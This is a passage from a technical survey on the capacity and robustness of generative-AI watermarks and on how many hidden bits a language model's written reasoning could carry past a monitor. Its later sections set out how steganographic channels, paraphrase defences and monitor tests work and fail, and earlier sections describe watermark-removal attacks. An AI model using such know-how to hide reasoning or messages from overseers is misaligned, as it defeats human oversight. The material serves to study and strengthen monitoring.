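A scheme can avoid the distortion budget by concentrating the mark in a few tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the first two tokens of a text could encode a different number for each of a billion users, but deleting those two tokens would remove the mark.

A detector meant to work on any passage of w tokens needs at least one marked token in every such passage. Locating the passage within a text of n tokens also takes information, and Li and colleagues show that wΔ must be at least about log₂(n/w). In a document of 10,000 tokens, the strong green-list budget allows a resolution of about 20 tokens and the gentle one about 140. The proof assumes that passages are independent, which is only roughly true of prose.

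### Capacity depends on what the decoder knows

Three results from 2026 seem to give different answers to how much a distortion-free watermark can carry, because each rests on different assumptions.

The highest figure comes from He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*. They extend the lowest possible miss rate from the previous section to m messages. With Q(x) again the probability of the text x and α the false alarm limit,

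error rate ≥ Σ max(Q(x) − α/m, 0)

where an error is a missed mark or a wrong message. The false alarm allowance has to be shared among the messages, so the error can reach zero only if every text has a surprisal of at least log₂ m + log₂(1/α). For a billion messages and an α of one in a million, that is again 50 bits.

For example, with α at 1%, a text with 20 evenly random bits can carry a 13-bit payload without error. A 14-bit payload fails at least 36% of the time, a 16-bit payload at least 84% and a 20-bit payload at least 99%. As texts grow longer, the false alarm allowance matters less, and the capacity approaches h bits per token. If the developer accepts some distortion, the capacity can rise to the highest entropy rate within the permitted divergence.

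A decoder can't reach that capacity if it doesn't know the model's probabilities, and it often doesn't because it may not have the prompt. In *ArcMark*, Gilani, Vithana and colleagues (2026) calculated the capacity without the probabilities when each token is a choice between two equally likely candidates from a very large vocabulary. The entropy is 1 bit per token, but the capacity is 1 − 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.279 bits per token.

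One way to reach this figure is to use the key and the message to give every token a random score between 0 and 1, then write whichever candidate scores higher. The written token's score is the larger of two random numbers if the decoder tries the right message, and a single random number if it tries a wrong one. The KL divergence between those two cases is 0.279 bits. At that rate, naming one of a billion users takes about 180 tokens instead of 50. A smaller share of the bits is lost when there are more candidates. With four equally likely ones, the same rule yields 0.92 bits out of a possible 2.

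*SimpleMark* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the capacity is zero under a stricter rule, which requires the token probabilities to stay exactly the same for every key and message. The token is then independent of the message and so carries no information about it. This result doesn't rule out all distortion-free watermarks that carry a message, because schemes such as ArcMark preserve the probabilities only on average over keys.

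A watermark that is distortion-free on average over keys can still be detected without the key if the key stays fixed. Kim and colleagues fixed one key, sent each of 10 prompts 10,000 times and recorded the next token. The total variation distance from unmarked output was 46–57% for ArcMark and 51–65% for BiMark, another scheme that is distortion-free on average. An observer who had learned the marked and unmarked distributions for a prompt could correctly classify a single token about three times in four.

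The order in which a model writes affects capacity too. In *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking*, Guo, Kann and colleagues (2026) derived the exact capacity for an idealized diffusion language model, where the watermarking software has access to some of the token probabilities in a block before it selects any of the block's tokens.

### Payload claims for text

Gilani and colleagues tested ArcMark with payloads of 1 to 4 bytes in 300 tokens. They report a perplexity of 3.94 for unmarked text of that length from the model Qwen3-8B, which corresponds to about 2 bits per token, or roughly 590 bits in total. The largest payload, 32 bits, uses about a twentieth of that. The claim is well within the bound, even after allowing for the loss when the decoder doesn't know the model's probabilities. The same payloads are also within the bound for BiMark and an older scheme called MPAC, which recovered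 the longer messages less often in those tests.

They also suggest that a watermark could contain the user's whole prompt. A 200-token prompt at 2 bits per token would need about 400 bits, which might fit in a 300-token reply if the decoder knew the model's probabilities. But ArcMark's decoder scores every possible message, and 2⁴⁰⁰ is far too many.

SimpleMark gives the developer an explicit distortion budget, so the ceiling on its payload is easy to compute. A KL budget of 0.05 nats per token is 0.072 bits per token, which allows at most 22 bits in 300 tokens. The 8-bit payload that Kim and colleagues used in their reasoning tests would fit. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the ceiling falls to 4.3 bits, so no decoder could recover 8 bits reliably from 300 tokens. For their lowest budgets, Kim and colleagues used texts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, which raises the ceiling at 0.01 nats to between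 7 and 14 bits.

### Images have far more room

Good image watermarks typically carry 100 to 200 bits, and progress beyond that has been so slow that many researchers think the field is close to its limit. In *We Can Hide More Bits*, Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tested this by counting the versions of an image that stay close enough to the original. Each message needs its own version, so the capacity is the logarithm of that count.

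They measured closeness by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the changes are smaller. A 256 × 256 pixel colour image consists of 196,608 values between 0 and 255. For a plain grey image at 40 decibels, a common quality target, they estimated a capacity of about 600,000 bits.

A simple construction comes close to that limit. At 42 decibels, it can shift each value by up to two steps in either direction, which gives five options per value, or 2.32 bits, and 456,509 bits for the image. Video Seal, a leading neural watermark, embedded far fewer bits when Petrov and colleagues retrained it on the same easy task, a single grey image with no edits to survive. It learned to embed 512 bits, but at 1,024 it got only 90% of the bits right. A much simpler linear model embedded 2,048.

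Real watermarks also have to survive cropping, rotation and compression. For the harshest crop they considered, Petrov and colleagues estimated a capacity of almost 100,000 bits, but they acknowledge that this method's estimates could be too high or too low. Their more cautious calculation gives a lower bound on capacity of 904 bits, so a system that embeds more than that doesn't contradict their result.

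They then built such a system, Chunky Seal, a much larger version of Video Seal that embeds 1,024 bits instead of 256 in ordinary photographs. Image quality is similar, and bit accuracy averages 99.15% across the tested edits, compared with 99.31% for Video Seal. If Chunky Seal's errors were independent, all 1,024 bits would almost never arrive intact. By the capacity formula for a noisy channel, an error-correcting code could then reliably deliver at most about 950 bits of message, which is still several times what earlier systems carried.

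Chunky Seal shows that image watermarks can carry more than a few hundred bits. How many more is less certain, because the estimates cover one kind of edit at a time, use a simplified version of JPEG compression, and scale up calculations made for images of 16 × 16 pixels. They also assume that the original image is known. According to Petrov and colleagues, not knowing it could reduce capacity by up to 10,240 bits, which is small compared with 600,000 but more than the guaranteed 904. They therefore haven't proved that robust image watermarks could carry 100,000 bits.

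### What EU law requires

According to *AI Act update*, a summary by Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, video and audio so that others can detect them as AI-generated or manipulated. The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and older systems had until 2 December to comply, according to *You Talkin to Me*, a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

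The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as voluntary. It lists separate duties to label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, and to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

Rules that require AI-generated content to be detectable do not require a watermark to carry a user's name or any other payload. Providers only have to solve detection, the easiest of the four tasks. Li and colleagues overread the requirement when they argue that the rules presume a mark from which someone can extract information, and would therefore be subject to the difficulties of attribution and extraction. A rule that required providers to identify the user would be much harder to meet, especially for short texts.

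Even detecting a watermark in the words themselves often fails when the text is short or predictable, but the law doesn't require watermarks. SoftwareSeni, a software company, lists metadata and signed records of origin under the C2PA industry standard as alternatives. A provider can attach these to text of any length because they don't depend on its entropy, but they are lost when someone copies the words into another document.

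A provider can therefore send a short or predictable answer with a machine-readable mark, but the mark generally won't stay with the words if someone copies them. Whether regulators will accept that is a legal question. Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* reports that the code calls for machine-readable solutions "where technically feasible", which gives providers some leeway with text that can't hold a watermark.

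## How much editing a watermark can survive

The text lengths and payloads in the last two sections mostly assume that the output reaches the detector unchanged. In practice, people reword text, crop pictures and compress files, sometimes to remove a watermark. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on how much random damage any watermark can withstand.

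### The point where nothing is left

Treat the marked output as a string of n symbols from an alphabet of size q, and suppose someone replaces every symbol with a uniformly random one. Each new symbol happens to equal the old one with probability 1/q, so on average the fraction of symbols that change is

1 − 1/q

The result is a uniformly random string, whatever the original was. It has zero mutual information with the key, so the detector flags it only as often as it flags any random string. A sound detector is one that almost never flags unmarked content, so it will almost never flag this string.

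A watermark that survived changes to slightly more than 1 − 1/q of its symbols would also have to survive this scrambling, which soundness rules out. The small margin is needed because the number of symbols changed by scrambling varies around its average. Weakening soundness doesn't help much, because a detector allowed to flag half of all random strings still misses about half of the scrambled ones.

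Francati and colleagues also give a construction that reaches the limit. The key is a random string of n symbols, which is also the marked output, and the detector counts the positions where a candidate agrees with it. An unrelated string agrees in about n/q positions. If an editor changes at most a fraction (1 − 1/q)(1 − δ) of the symbols, noticeably more than n/q still agree, and the chance that an unrelated string agrees in as many positions is at most e^(−δ²n/3q). With 16,384 bits, of which an editor may change up to 45%, that chance is less than one in 700 billion. Nobody would use this as a watermark, because every output would be the same string, but it proves that the limit can't be any lower.

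For bits, the threshold is one half. Francati and colleagues write that no watermark can stay robust once an adversary changes more than half of the encoded bits. This means that no scheme withstands every way of changing that many bits, including changing them at random. The number of flipped bits alone doesn't determine whether the mark survives. If someone flipped every bit, for example, a detector could flip them all back. The capacity of a channel that randomly flips a fraction f of its bits is 1 − h(f), where h is the binary entropy function. This capacity is zero at f = 0.5 and rises again as f increases further.

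### Bits, pixels and tokens

| Symbols that carry the mark | Alphabet size q | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 2 | 50% |
| Colour values from 0 to 255 | 256 | 99.6% |
| Tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000 | 99.998% |

At the threshold for tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens would keep on average 0.02 of its original tokens, and the rest would be unreadable. The bound therefore rules out only claims that no one makes about text, and it doesn't determine whether a watermark survives a rewrite that changes 30% of the words.

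Text watermarks fail much earlier than this because of their design. Many schemes use the key and the last few tokens to decide which tokens are green. If each decision depends on a window of five tokens, including the new one, the evidence survives only where all five tokens do. Replacing 20% of the tokens at random leaves 33% of the windows intact, and replacing half leaves 3%. A scheme with one fixed green list survives more editing. With the strong bias from the earlier section, replacing half the tokens raises the length that a counting test needs from about 30 tokens to about 140, and replacing nine tenths raises it to about 3,700.

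The threshold matters more for images because several image watermarks store a string of bits in a hidden representation of the picture, and an edit that leaves the picture looking the same can flip a large share of those bits.

### Codes that look random

A usable watermark needs a different string for every output, and the strings should look random to anyone without the key. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced pseudorandom codes, which produce a fresh codeword each time. Without the key, no efficient program can tell the codewords from random bits, but the key's holder can recognize a codeword even after it has been damaged.

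In the version that matters here, the key is a list of secret triples of positions. The software picks random bits such that the three bits in nearly every triple add up to an even number. Random bits satisfy about half the triples, so the detector looks for an excess. If editing flips each bit with probability f, a triple that held before still holds with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2f)³

That is 76% when f is 10%, 56% when it is 26%, and 50.003% when it is 48%. Finding the triples without the key amounts to learning parity with noise, the same problem that the security of the low-entropy text watermark described earlier relies on.

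*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) describes pseudorandom codes as a way around the trade-off between undetectability and robustness, since earlier undetectable text watermarks were only very weakly robust. Christ and Gunn's text watermark tolerates cropping and a constant rate of random substitutions and deletions. Deletions are hard to handle because each one moves every later word up by one place. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) handles insertions as well. Pseudorandom codes can tolerate any rate of random bit flips below one half if they are long enough, and Francati and colleagues' bound shows that no scheme can do better.

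### The crop-and-resize test

*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) describes a scheme that embeds a pseudorandom code in images made by Stable Diffusion 2.1. The model starts with 16,384 random numbers, called latents, and gradually turns them into an image. The scheme uses a codeword to set the signs of the latents and leaves their sizes random. To check an image, the detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting latents, then reads their signs.

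They tested the watermark against ten types of attack and concluded that existing removal attacks fail unless they significantly degrade the image. Strong JPEG compression, for instance, lowered the detection rate from 100% to 94% but visibly blurred the pictures. The ten types were changes of brightness and contrast, blur, noise, compression, several ways of regenerating the image with another model, and adversarial perturbations, and none of them moved or rescaled the picture.

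Francati and colleagues tested a wider range of edits and measured how many signs were recovered incorrectly. The last column below gives the capacity calculated from their figures with the formula for a noisy channel, treating the errors as independent.

| Edit | Wrong signs | Capacity left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 10% | 8,700 |
| Shrinking, then enlarging to the old size | 12.1% | 7,700 |
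| Cropping, then padding with black | 16.7% | 5,700 |
| Noise, blur or colour changes | at most 26% | at least 2,800 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 32% | 1,600 |
| Heavy WebP compression | 34% | 1,200 |
| Cropping, then enlarging to the old size | 48.07% in one example | 18 |

In more than 1,000 cases, cropping a narrow border from the image and enlarging the rest to the original size produced error rates close to 50%. The decoder never recovered the codeword, though the images looked nearly the same as before.

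The robustness Gunn and colleagues claimed is within the bound. Every edit in the table except the last leaves well under half of the signs wrong, and no theorem rules out detection at those error rates. Their claim also holds for the attacks they tested, but it does not extend to everyday editing, and it took an experiment to show that. They also recovered 512-bit messages from attacked images. This is possible only up to an error rate of just under 40%, because above that rate the capacity of the signs is less than 512 bits.

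### Moved or erased

Francati and colleagues present the result as a practical instance of the theoretical limit and call the watermark in their example irretrievable. They acknowledge that a crop and resize is a structured transformation, while their theorem assumes independent random replacement, but they understate how much this difference matters.

Even if the flips were random, an error rate of 48.07% would be just below the threshold. About 8,508 of the 16,384 signs would still be right, compared with 8,192 by chance. A detector that knew the exact codeword could recognize it with a false alarm risk of less than one in a million. The actual detector has to rely on the triples because each image has its own codeword, which the detector doesn't know. At this error rate, the expected excess over chance is less than one triple out of about 16,000, while chance variation is about 63. The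 code's design therefore fails while the signs still contain enough information to detect the watermark. By the formula above, a detector that only counts triples, with a false positive rate of 1%, stops working at an error rate of about 36%.

The flips are systematic, though, because each latent describes mainly one small patch of the picture, and enlarging a cropped picture moves most of its content into other patches. The detector then compares each sign with the wrong position in the codeword. The other rows of the table support this explanation. The error rate is only 16.7% when the picture loses its border but the rest stays in place, and 12.1% when resizing blurs the picture. Francati and colleagues also shrank images and padded them with black, which moves the content without cutting anything off, and the error rate again reached about 50%. Shrinking a cropped and enlarged picture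 back to its previous scale before detection should restore most of the signs.

Research on image watermarks supports the same conclusion. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) concludes that recovery after cropping or resizing is a problem of synchronization, not signal strength. *AnchorMark* (2026) identifies the same problem with rotation, which misaligns watermarks that tie each payload bit to a position in the latents. It recovers the payload by restoring the alignment. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) adds a second signal to the image that lets the detector identify and undo the transformation. *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking* (2025) trains a network to estimate the transformation. This made other watermarks more robust, although errors in the estimate add to those of the watermark reader.

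A detector could also try many possible alignments. Trying 1,000 of them can raise the false positive rate a thousandfold, so the detector would need about 10 more bits of evidence to keep that rate unchanged. A correctly aligned image provides thousands more bits than needed. Computing time is the bigger problem, since every attempt requires running the image model backwards again.

The theorem is correct, and the experiment shows that this detector fails after a routine edit, but the bound doesn't establish that the edit erased the information. The problem is still hard. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* calls geometric robustness one of the field's least satisfactorily resolved requirements, and reports that the most resistant schemes carry no message.

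### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves a much broader result, that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with limited computing power can remove without significantly lowering the quality of the output, whereas a weak one only has to survive a specified set of edits.

The first assumption is that the attacker has a quality oracle, a way to tell whether a changed output still answers the prompt as well as the original did. The second is that the attacker has a perturbation oracle, which makes random changes that preserve quality with at least some fixed probability. A long enough series of these changes must also be able to lead from any good answer to any other. The attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know which scheme is in use. The new output doesn't have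 to mean the same as the old one. If the prompt asked for an essay, any other essay that would get the same grade will do.

The proof treats the attack as a random walk among good answers. After a number of steps called the mixing time, the walk's position is practically independent of where it began, and therefore of the key, so the detector flags the output no more often than its false positive rate. The scrambling argument of Francati and colleagues reaches the same result by turning the output into noise, whereas this attack keeps the output good throughout.

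The basic theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false positive rate, or 45% if ε is 10%. The factor of one half arises because this version requires the walk to mix only among answers of at least median quality. An extended version raises this rate to nearly 1 − ε, the most that any attacker can count on.

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking an answer is no harder than writing one, and that better models will make checking easier. On the second, they point out that a prompt with only one good answer leaves no room for changes, but also no room for a watermark. This argument is incomplete because the attack needs more than the many good answers a watermark requires. It also needs a way to get from one to another through a series of good answers.

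The theorem doesn't specify the mixing time, which could be a few hundred steps or too many to ever carry out. To show that the attack is feasible, Zhang and colleagues tried it on three text watermarks, using 200-token news texts from Llama 2, a small open model. The average detection scores fell below the usual threshold for a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4 rated the changed texts only slightly worse than the originals, with average scores of −0.07 to −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, but these averages cover only texts on which the attack had succeeded.

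### Testing the two assumptions

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on longer texts, using human judges. They had Llama 3.1 write 270 texts, watermarked under three schemes. The prompts covered school work, journalism and fiction, and ranged from open to narrow. They then ran random walks with seven kinds of change, from swapping single words to paraphrasing whole documents.

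The test for mixing used two different answers to the same prompt. A long walk started from one of them, and a language model then had to identify which of the two the result came from. If the walk had mixed completely, the model could only have guessed. In 4,555 such tests, with walks of 100 to 1,000 steps, Llama 3.1 identified the right origin 98.84% of the time and stronger models identified it in the remaining cases, so the walks had not come close to mixing.

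To test quality checks, they compared automated judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 795 changed texts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o that they trained for the task, reached an F1 score of 77.4%. (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.) The judge's mistakes accumulate over a walk with hundreds of steps.

On average, the attacks removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases. Human reviewers judged about 60% of a sample of the resulting texts to be worse than the originals. The success rate was 10.5% when counting only texts that kept their quality.

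These averages cover 21 combinations of scheme and type of change, and an attacker can choose among the types. After human review, the success rate ranged from zero to 49%. Against the most resistant of the three schemes, the most effective type of change succeeded only 18% of the time. The reviewers were ten volunteers who saw at most 20 texts per combination, so the individual rates are rough.

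The mixing test also sets a stricter standard than watermark removal requires. An edited story can keep enough of its plot to be matched to its original even after all statistical evidence of the key is gone. In these experiments, the judges matched every text to its original, yet a quarter of the watermarks disappeared. Mixing is sufficient for removal but not necessary, so slow mixing undermines the proof but doesn't show that watermarks are safe.

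Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that one good answer can always be turned into another through a series of good answers. The intermediate versions between a story like *Star Wars* and one like *The Lord of the Rings* would probably be too muddled to pass a strict quality check.

*Watermarks in the Sand* proves that an attacker with both oracles can remove the watermark, and *Sandcastles in the Storm* shows that the tools it tested were poor substitutes for those oracles. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every watermark will fail in practice. The experiments can't support a lasting guarantee either, because their automated judges date largely from 2024 and better ones would help the attacker. Both papers also leave out the simplest way to avoid a watermark, which is to have an unmarked model of similar quality write a new text. Someone with such a model can do this however robust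 the first model's watermark is.

### Computer code

Some of these objections are weaker when the output is a program. An attacker can run tests to check that a changed program still works, and programmers already use obfuscators, which rewrite code without changing what it does. In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a removal theorem for code watermarks that depend on short runs of tokens, as most established schemes do.

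The theorem applies to sets of rewriting rules in which every change can be reversed and doing nothing is always an option. Such rules may divide programs into separate islands, each made up of all the programs that the rules can reach from a given starting point. After enough random rewrites, the resulting program provably carries almost no information about where on its island the rewriting started. But the rewrites can't move a program to another island, and watermarked programs might cluster on islands where the detector responds more often.

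To exclude that, Zhang, Li and colleagues assume distribution consistency, which means that the detector responds equally often on every island. The miss rate then approaches 1 − ε, so a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would miss 99% of rewritten programs. This result depends heavily on the assumption, because once the walk's position no longer depends on where it started, only a difference between islands could still reveal the watermark. The assumption held on 96.11% of the 1,620 islands they tested. It is plausible for these watermarks because rewriting breaks up short runs of tokens. A watermark in the program's behaviour or choice of algorithm could violate it, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply.

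They also ran four ordinary obfuscators on watermarked code, using two models, two programming languages and three watermarking schemes. For each language, at least one tool pushed every detector's AUROC below 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. The theorem concerns endless random rewriting, which these tools don't do, so the experiment is separate evidence and probably more useful to a developer. The quality tests check only whether the program works. Obfuscated code is hard to read and often looks obfuscated, so a teacher or code reviewer may well notice the rewriting even though the watermark is gone.

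## How many hidden bits written reasoning can carry

A watermark encodes information for the developer in a model's choice of words. A model could use the same freedom of choice to pass a message that the developer can't see, either to another model or to itself. This would undermine one argument for safety, as Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) explain in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. Some plans take so many steps that a model has to work them out in writing, so if no such steps appear in the chain of thought, an overseer can argue that the model isn't making the plan. The argument fails if the model can hide those steps in text about something else.

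### The ceiling on an undetectable message

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the monitor's job as a statistical test. The monitor sees a text and has to decide whether it is ordinary text, with distribution P_C, or text with a hidden message, with distribution P_S. A scheme is ε-secure if

D(P_C‖P_S) < ε

where D is the KL divergence, and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. With ε at 0.01 bits, Pinsker's inequality implies that a monitor that sees both kinds of text equally often can classify at most 53% of them correctly. At zero divergence it can only guess, however much computing power it has.

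Perfect security limits the length of the message. Suppose the sender picks one of 2^B equally likely messages and the receiver always recovers it. Under any given key, a text stands for only one message, so it can't occur more often than that message does, which is with probability 2^(−B). Ordinary text has the same distribution, so for every text x that the sender might write,

B ≤ log₂(1/P_C(x))

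The right-hand side is the surprisal of the text. A message hidden without a statistical trace can therefore contain no more bits than the entropy of the text that carries it. The same limit applies to the payload of a distortion-free watermark.

A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 bits per token can undetectably hide at most 500 bits, or about 62 characters at 8 bits each. A claim that it could hide 1,000 bits undetectably would contradict this bound. Some schemes adapt the length of the message to the text, and *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) scores them by the share of each text's surprisal that they use.

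*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a construction that approaches the ceiling for sources in which each letter depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. As the construction processes the text in longer blocks, the number of hidden bits per letter approaches the entropy of the source.

Short texts can carry fewer hidden bits per word. A coupling pairs messages with texts without changing the probabilities of either, and *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) states that every perfectly secure scheme for hiding messages comes from one. The text carries H(message) + H(text) − H(message, text) bits about the message, so the best coupling has the lowest joint entropy, H(message, text). Suppose the ordinary text is one of two words, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Its entropy is 0.92 bits, but Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in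 *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, calculate that it can carry only 0.46 bits about a fair coin flip. Two such words chosen together can carry 1.39 bits about two flips, or 0.70 bits per word.

### The square-root law

The 500-bit ceiling assumes that the sender can match the distribution of ordinary text exactly. A sender who gets the distribution slightly wrong leaves some evidence with every change, and the evidence adds up.

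*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) analyzes how much can be hidden in a simple case. The ordinary material is a string of n independent binary digits, each of which is 1 with probability p. The sender uses about m of them to carry the payload, which makes those digits 1 with a different probability q. The monitor counts the ones. The payload shifts the count by m(q − p) on average, while chance variation is proportional to √n. If m grows faster than √n, the monitor can detect the payload with any desired reliability once n is large enough. If m grows more slowly than √n, every possible detector approaches guessing as n increases.

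Suppose p is 50% and q is 60%. In a string of 10,000 digits, a payload of 1,000 digits adds 100 ones, which is two standard deviations. In a string of a million digits, a payload that is also 10% of the string adds 10,000 ones, or 20 standard deviations, and the monitor will almost certainly detect it. To keep the excess at two standard deviations, the sender has to limit the payload to 10,000 digits, which is only ten times the original payload in a string a hundred times as long.

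The exact form of the square-root law depends on the model. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) states that in steganography, on the order of √n changes can carry √n × log n bits. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves a square-root law for material in which each symbol depends on the one before, provided the sender's changes are independent of each other. Ker adds that the two parties need a secret key at least proportional in length to the payload, because otherwise the monitor can search the places where the payload might be.

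If an imperfect sender can safely hide 50 bits in 1,000 tokens, then under the square-root law it can hide about 500 bits in 100,000 tokens. For a perfect sender, the ceiling rises from 500 bits to 50,000 over the same increase in length.

Which regime applies depends on what the sender knows. *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) explains that perfect steganography is possible for a sender with perfect knowledge of the ordinary material, and that the square-root law holds when the sender's knowledge is imperfect but the detector's is perfect. It also complains that papers sometimes leave these assumptions unstated. (Unlimited samples can replace knowledge of the probabilities, and the 2008 construction does without them.)

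The 2009 proof was motivated by digital media such as photographs, for which it seemed unlikely that anyone would ever build a perfectly secure system. Language models changed this for text, because software that runs a model can read the exact probability of every next token and so has the exact distribution of the model's output. The linear ceiling applies to such software as long as the monitor expects text from that model and not from a person.

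A model that writes its own chain of thought may not know its own token probabilities well enough to match them, so it is less clear which law applies. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) found in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* that GPT-4 could sometimes state its token probabilities for whole sentences, but only in toy settings. GPT-4 is old, and nobody has shown which law describes current models. Anyone who uses the square-root law to argue that long transcripts are fairly safe is therefore assuming that the model can't match its own probabilities.

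### What a paraphrase leaves

An overseer who can't detect a hidden message can still try to destroy it by having a trusted model rewrite the text. Motwani and colleagues describe writing as two steps. The model first picks a meaning, then a wording for it. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and draws a fresh wording at random. By the data processing inequality, the receiver can learn no more from the new text than the meaning contains, so

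hidden bits after paraphrase ≤ H(meaning)

Suppose 440 of the 500 bits in the earlier example determine how the model phrases things and the other 60 determine what it says. An ideal paraphrase would then lower the upper bound on hidden bits from 500 to 60.

This theorem is a converse, so by itself it doesn't establish that any information gets through a paraphraser. Motwani and colleagues nevertheless present it as showing that paraphrasing can't remove the channel entirely. Their better argument is that agents often have a real choice of what to say, such as the order in which they do their tasks. A paraphraser without access to the reasons for that order can't safely change it, so whatever the order conveys stays in the text.

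The best-known measurement, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023). They built the strongest hiding schemes they could, as stand-ins for what future models might do. The schemes hid random bits in answers to questions, including algebra problems, and GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the answers. The test measured how many bits a decoder could still recover and whether the answers were still good. When the paraphraser also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to it, almost all the hidden information disappeared, but honest answers also got somewhat worse. Roger and Greenblatt reported that no scheme got more than 3 bits per kilobyte through.

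At 3 bits per kilobyte, an answer in the algebra test, about 750 bytes long, carries roughly two hidden bits. A thousand tokens of English, or about 4 kilobytes, carries 12 bits, about a fortieth of the 500-bit ceiling. The rate describes the best schemes that two researchers could build in 2023, so it is not a proven limit on what survives paraphrasing, and a better scheme could exceed it.

Later work suggests that the choice of scheme matters a great deal. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) used four open models to hide messages in the content of the reasoning instead of its wording. Each chain of thought carried about 4.4 to 6.4 bits before accounting for errors. In all eight combinations of model and benchmark, more messages survived a standard paraphrase intact than with a comparable word-based scheme. A paraphraser that targeted the scheme was much more effective, cutting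 the share of intact messages by 58 to 72 percentage points. Zhou and May didn't test whether a monitor could detect the messages, so their results don't establish security in Cachin's sense.

A stricter remedy also removes the choice of meaning. Pandey and colleagues studied an agent that reads a private record and tells another agent which of 16 departments should handle it. If software reduces every message to a standard form that names only the department, the receiver's decisions don't change, and the message can reveal little else. They prove a limit for any private yes/no fact that is equally likely to be yes or no whatever the right department is. The number of bits each message leaks about that fact is at most twice the fraction of messages that name the wrong department. In their test this limit was 0.028 bits per message, and it holds even if the two agents share a secret key.

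This works because the task needs only one of 16 labels. A chain of thought would no longer be useful if it were reduced to a label. In Zhou and May's tests, models that had to answer without written reasoning lost 20 to 43 percentage points of accuracy.

### What a message is worth to its receiver

Cachin's definition compares a text with ordinary text. Pandey and colleagues prove that an agent can pass such a comparison and still leak private information. They consider a monitor that knows the exact distribution of the agent's messages, the distribution of the private facts the agent can access, and how an honest agent would behave, but not which private fact lay behind each message. Even if the messages have exactly the expected distribution, the leak can be anything from zero to a computable maximum. With two equally common messages and a private fact that is equally likely to be true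 or false, the leak can be anything from 0 bits to 1 bit, which is all the information in the private fact.

The ordinary distribution of a model's reasoning may not be available. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that collecting samples of innocent reasoning is circular, because it requires already knowing which reasoning is innocent. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models and training methods.

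They propose to measure what the text does for its reader. Someone sets a task with a score, such as the share of questions answered correctly. The usable information in a text is the gain it brings:

usable information = best expected score with the text − best expected score without it

The steganographic gap is the suspected receiver's gain minus the gain of a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised version, which is 1 if only the receiver benefits and 0 if both benefit equally.

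The size of the gap does not indicate how many bits are hidden. Suppose the receiver must choose between two equally likely options. One hidden bit raises its success rate from 50% to 100% while the sentinel stays at 50%, so the gap is 50 percentage points and the normalised gap is 1. If the text instead carries 400 hidden bits that are irrelevant to the choice, the gap is zero.

In one experiment, models learned to track a series of coin flips in private code words. Reading the coded text raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that knew half of the code gained 37 points, for a normalised gap of 0.29. The gap was 0.92 when the sentinel knew none of the code. Anwar and colleagues then trained a paraphraser to shrink the gap without changing the receiver's answers. It nearly closed the gap by making the text clear to the sentinel, so an overseer could use it to read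 the reasoning rather than just scramble it.

To use the measure for monitoring, an overseer must be able to capture the text and show it to both readers, observe their responses without real-world consequences, and see the effects during the test. Chains of thought usually meet these conditions. The test would miss a message that has an effect only weeks later, or only in a situation that the test doesn't include.

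The choice of task matters for the same reason. Some of their partly enciphered texts showed almost no gap when the task was to predict the answer to a problem, but a large one when the task was to spot remarks about being tested. The choice of sentinel also matters, because a weak sentinel can gain more from a text than the receiver does simply because it knew less beforehand, and this can hide a real gap.

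Text with a gap of zero can still be harmful. In another test, a model learned to summarize loan applications so that the summaries favoured one nationality without mentioning it. The sentinel could use the summaries at least as well as the receiver, so there was no positive gap. Anwar and colleagues consider this result correct because the code was public. An overseer would need a different test to detect discrimination.

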